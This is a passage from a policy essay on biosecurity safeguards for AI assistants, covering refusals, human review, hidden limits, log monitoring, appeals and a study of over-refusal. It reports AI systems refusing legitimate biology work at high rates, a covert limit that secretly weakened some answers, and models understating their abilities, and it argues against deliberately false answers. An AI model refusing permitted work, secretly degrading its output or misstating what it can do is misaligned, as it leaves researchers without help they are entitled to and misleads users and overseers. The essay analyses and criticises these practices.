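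A month later, the team wants to add an experiment and asks which new mutations might let the virus escape the vaccine. This request concerns one of the seven outcomes in the July policy and goes beyond the approved plan. The assistant can summarise published research on mutations already found in patients for any of the three users. It should send the approved team's request to predict new mutations to a human reviewer, and decline the same request from an anonymous user.

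### Choosing between the four outcomes

OpenAI's rule for dual-use subjects is a reasonable starting point for partial help. It has the model give neutral facts but leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the danger. If someone wants forbidden help for an acceptable purpose, the model declines to give that help and suggests another way to achieve the purpose. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model offers to help appeal the insurer's decision instead.

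The Model Spec also lets the model transform some restricted material the user supplies. This should cover proofreading a finished manuscript, since the scientist already has its contents. Yet *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* describes a user who could not get a manuscript checked for spelling. Even a sensible rule for the model helps little if a separate filter overrides it.

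A safe assistant would refuse some requests no matter who sends them. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's published document on how it wants Claude to behave, and is separate from the rules for its biology classifier. It tells Claude not to provide real uplift towards a biological weapon, even when the user is probably doing vaccine research. It also warns against judging a request by superficial features, and does not treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

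Human review is the scarcest of the four options. With the invented figures used earlier, a filter that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate requests would flag about 50,000 of every million, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours. A service that received a million biology requests a day would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. A stronger model therefore has to clear most flags first, and people should see only requests where the answer matters and the remaining doubt is about facts they can check. Even an automatic second check adds delay, and one user on the OpenAI forum planned to return to Claude because the "secondary classifier" was so slow.

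### Whether users should see the limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a hidden safeguard that weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems. Goldman (2026) points out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the biology and cybersecurity restrictions were visible from the start. Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

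AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and made the limit visible. Its revised system card of 11 June describes a switch to an Opus model, as in biology. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change, but wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

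The assistant can tell users that it has restricted an answer without revealing what triggered the restriction. The public-health team needs to know that the assistant left out the forecast, that the reason is biosecurity, and that a reviewer could release it, but not which phrase or file set off the filter. The best argument for hiding the restriction itself is that attackers who see exactly which requests fail can reword them until one succeeds. The developer can address that separately by limiting attempts.

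When local law forces a model to omit something, OpenAI requires the model to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. Developers could apply the same rule to biology. It would matter most in products that other companies build on these models, where the person reading the answer may never see the developer's own notice.

### Whether an answer may ever be deliberately weak or false

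Some people might accept an assistant giving false answers if only attackers received them. A would-be attacker who follows a faulty procedure loses weeks, whereas one who is refused can immediately try another model.

No filter is accurate enough to target false answers this way. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 526 legitimate requests for every dangerous one. If the assistant misled everyone the filter flagged, it would mislead hundreds of honest people, some of whom might be running a diagnostic laboratory, to hinder one attacker. Experts who knew about the policy would also have to doubt every answer. An attacker could check the reply against one from an open-weight model.

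Claude's constitution sets nearly the same standard. Claude should basically never lie, and if it helps with only part of a task, it should not pretend that this is its best work. It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". The hidden limit on Fable 5 fits badly with this standard, even though Anthropic applied it through its safeguards rather than leaving the choice to Claude.

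Small inaccuracies in a refusal matter too. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* discusses Claude models that understate their abilities, and compares this with a parent who tells a child that the raisins have run out because the parent doesn't want to hand over any more. An analyst who hears that the assistant "can't" process a file may spend an hour converting it to another format. OpenAI's models refuse with the words "I can't help with that", which most people understand as a polite no. In technical work, "I won't analyse this file because of a biosecurity restriction" is clearer and hardly any longer.

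The assistant can give a simplified or partial answer if it labels the answer as such. It can also give false answers for a legitimate purpose if the user knows about them, for instance in a training exercise where staff look for planted mistakes.

### Monitoring unpublished research

The second step depends on stored history, such as the 30 days of prompts and answers that Anthropic keeps for its strongest models. These records can reveal a dangerous question split into parts. They can also reveal the use of stolen credentials, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes as hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

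Scientists have good reasons to object. If the data leaked, a rival could publish first, or an outbreak finding could cause panic before anyone had checked it. Privacy rules also apply to patient samples. Wybitul adds that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and recommends tools that let a developer study usage without exposing individual users.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep the logs and review any flags themselves. More than 100 customers helped design it, many of whom work under rules about who may read certain records. OpenAI announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes it as a way to monitor for safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

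This is a good compromise for a hospital or a large university, but the person who receives the flags should not belong to the research group that caused them or report to its head. A biosafety officer or research security office would be better. The developer should also receive the most serious flags, because a front organisation would ignore flags about its own work.

Small laboratories get less data protection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June retention rule still applies to subscribers without an enterprise account. A researcher with a personal subscription therefore has less control over their data than a bank with an enterprise account, which seems backwards if the researcher is studying an outbreak.

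If the developer keeps conversations for only 30 days, it will miss anyone who spreads their questions over six months. Keeping every conversation for years would catch more of these people, but would greatly reduce users' privacy. For verified users, the developer could delete the text after 30 days and keep a short entry for each request that records the project, the type of request, the decision and the reason. These entries would show if a user gradually moved from diagnostics towards altering a virus, but would not contain the laboratory's results. They would not be detailed enough to prove much, so the developer should ask the user about the change before considering a ban.

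### Who hears appeals, and how quickly

Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeal* describes three kinds of complaint. People with banned accounts can fill in a form, people who have received a warning can write an email, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can request a review. Anthropic's Safeguards team investigates the bans and the pauses. The page gives no deadline, and according to a notice at the top, replies are taking longer than normal.

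None of these routes is designed for a single blocked question, which is the most common problem for scientists. Pausing an organisation also affects members whose own accounts are in good standing.

Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* sets a target of two business days for deciding on security researchers' applications. For its free research credits, Anthropic does a biosecurity assessment of every application and treats its decisions as final. Refusing appeals may be acceptable for a grant, since the applicant loses only the money, but it would be a poor rule for access that a surveillance laboratory uses every day.

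Answering an appeal within two business days would be quick enough for the study of the mosquito-borne virus, but it is too slow in an outbreak, because a team that appeals on Friday afternoon might wait until Tuesday. Public-health agencies and reference laboratories could register in advance for an emergency route, where a biologist on duty answers within a few hours. This biologist should not be the person who made the original decision. Longer disputes about what the rules allow could wait for a neutral appeals body.

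Attackers would claim emergencies too. Registration in advance stops most of them, because a stranger who first appears during a crisis would not have access to the emergency route. The duty biologist can also confirm with the agency that the outbreak and the request are real. If nobody replies in time, the assistant should give the best partial answer it can and the contact details of a laboratory that can help. It should not release the full answer automatically, because an attacker could then get it by flooding the reviewers with appeals.

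### Plotting usefulness against risk

A developer deciding how strict to make the assistant would want to plot each setting by how useful the assistant is to legitimate users and how much risky help it gives. The developer can rule out any setting that another setting matches on every measure and beats on at least one. The remaining settings form the frontier, and choosing among them means accepting more of one harm to get less of another.

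*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, by Dipesh Tharu Mahato of New York University, tries to draw such curves for biology assistants. Mahato keeps four measures apart:

- the assistant's accuracy on ordinary biology tasks
- how often safeguards interfere with legitimate questions
- how much more often they interfere with dual-use requests than with matched harmless ones
- how often correct answers to questions about hazardous knowledge still reach the user

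Interference includes warnings and edits as well as refusals. In most of the tests, Mahato required the upper end of the statistical estimate for interference with harmless requests to stay below 20%.

The study also separates the developer's own safeguards from a filter that a customer adds. If the developer blocks a share *p* of harmless requests and the filter blocks a share *d* of the rest, the total share blocked is *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. For example, if the developer blocks 30% and the filter blocks 10% of the rest, together they block 37%. Adjusting the filter cannot bring the total below 30%.

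Mahato first ran 562 public test questions through four models and six added filters. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of the questions in a set labelled legitimate, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, so both exceeded the limit even without an added filter. Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini refused none. The best result came from a small Claude model checking Gemini's answers. It interfered with 3.3% of the legitimate questions held back for testing, intervened on dual-use requests at a rate 59.6 percentage points higher than on harmless ones, and did not reduce Gemini's score on ordinary biology.

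That result did not hold up. Mahato had designed this analysis after seeing the data, then set the rules in advance for a second round with two other models. The small Claude model failed the second round because it often returned malformed output, which the rules counted as failure. Two of the six combinations passed, both using Claude Opus 4.5, but not because of the added filters. Anthropic's service had refused all 47 dual-use requests before they reached either filter, along with 21 of the 47 matched harmless requests. The combinations still passed because the 20% limit in that round applied to ordinary research tasks, which the safeguards rarely interrupted.

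A third round applied the limit to matched harmless requests, using 104 new pairs. Anthropic's service alone refused 92 of the requests labeled in the dataset as ones a model should refuse, and 31 of the harmless ones. Adding one filter caught three more of the requests that should be refused and no more of the harmless ones. Adding the other caught no more of the requests that should be refused and interfered with 11 more harmless ones, though some of these cases may again have been malformed output. Neither combination met the limit.

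Mahato then tested whether AI judges could tell how much sensitive detail remained in an edited answer. The judges recognised the direction of a change between 36% and 59% of the time, well short of the 90% the study required. Asking about one criterion at a time helped by roughly 8 percentage points, and using ranked categories instead of fine-grained scores helped by roughly 11. This is a problem for partial help, because a developer can count the answers its system shortened much more easily than it can confirm that those answers are safe.

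The curves therefore describe test scores, not real danger. Biosecurity experts have not independently confirmed the labels on the 104 pairs, the tests covered only a few models, and an attempt to repeat the work with another company's model failed because the model was unavailable. The most useful lesson is that a hospital adding its own filter to Claude should first check what Anthropic already blocks. Otherwise, the filter may annoy the hospital's scientists without stopping anything new.

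### What developers should publish

Developers should publish at least the following, every few months and after any major change to a model or filter:

- **Blocked legitimate requests**, by task and by user group, as a share of biology requests and including areas the developer restricts on purpose.
- **Missed dangerous requests**, by broad type of task, from tests by outside specialists, with the number of tests.
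- **Review times and successful appeals**, for blocked requests as well as applications, including the slowest tenth of reviews and with outbreak cases listed separately.
- **Incidents**, including approved users who broke the rules and urgent health work that a safeguard stopped.

Wybitul suggests measuring the effect on users through partial rollouts before a full launch, which would provide some of these figures early. A developer could give the new system to a tenth of its biology users and compare their completed tasks and complaints with everyone else's.

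Publishing missed requests in fine detail would show attackers which kinds of requests to try. Marshall and colleagues keep their worst-performing theme confidential for this reason. A developer can publish results for broad groups such as "experimental design" and give the details to government testers and independent auditors.

Outside checks matter because the developer both sets the standard and reports whether it met that standard. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, points out that the company let third parties examine a near-final model for several other risks but disclosed no independent assessment for this one. The reviewers want outsiders to verify the main claims. Independent biologists could check the safeguards by judging a sample of blocked and answered requests, with users'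 identities removed.
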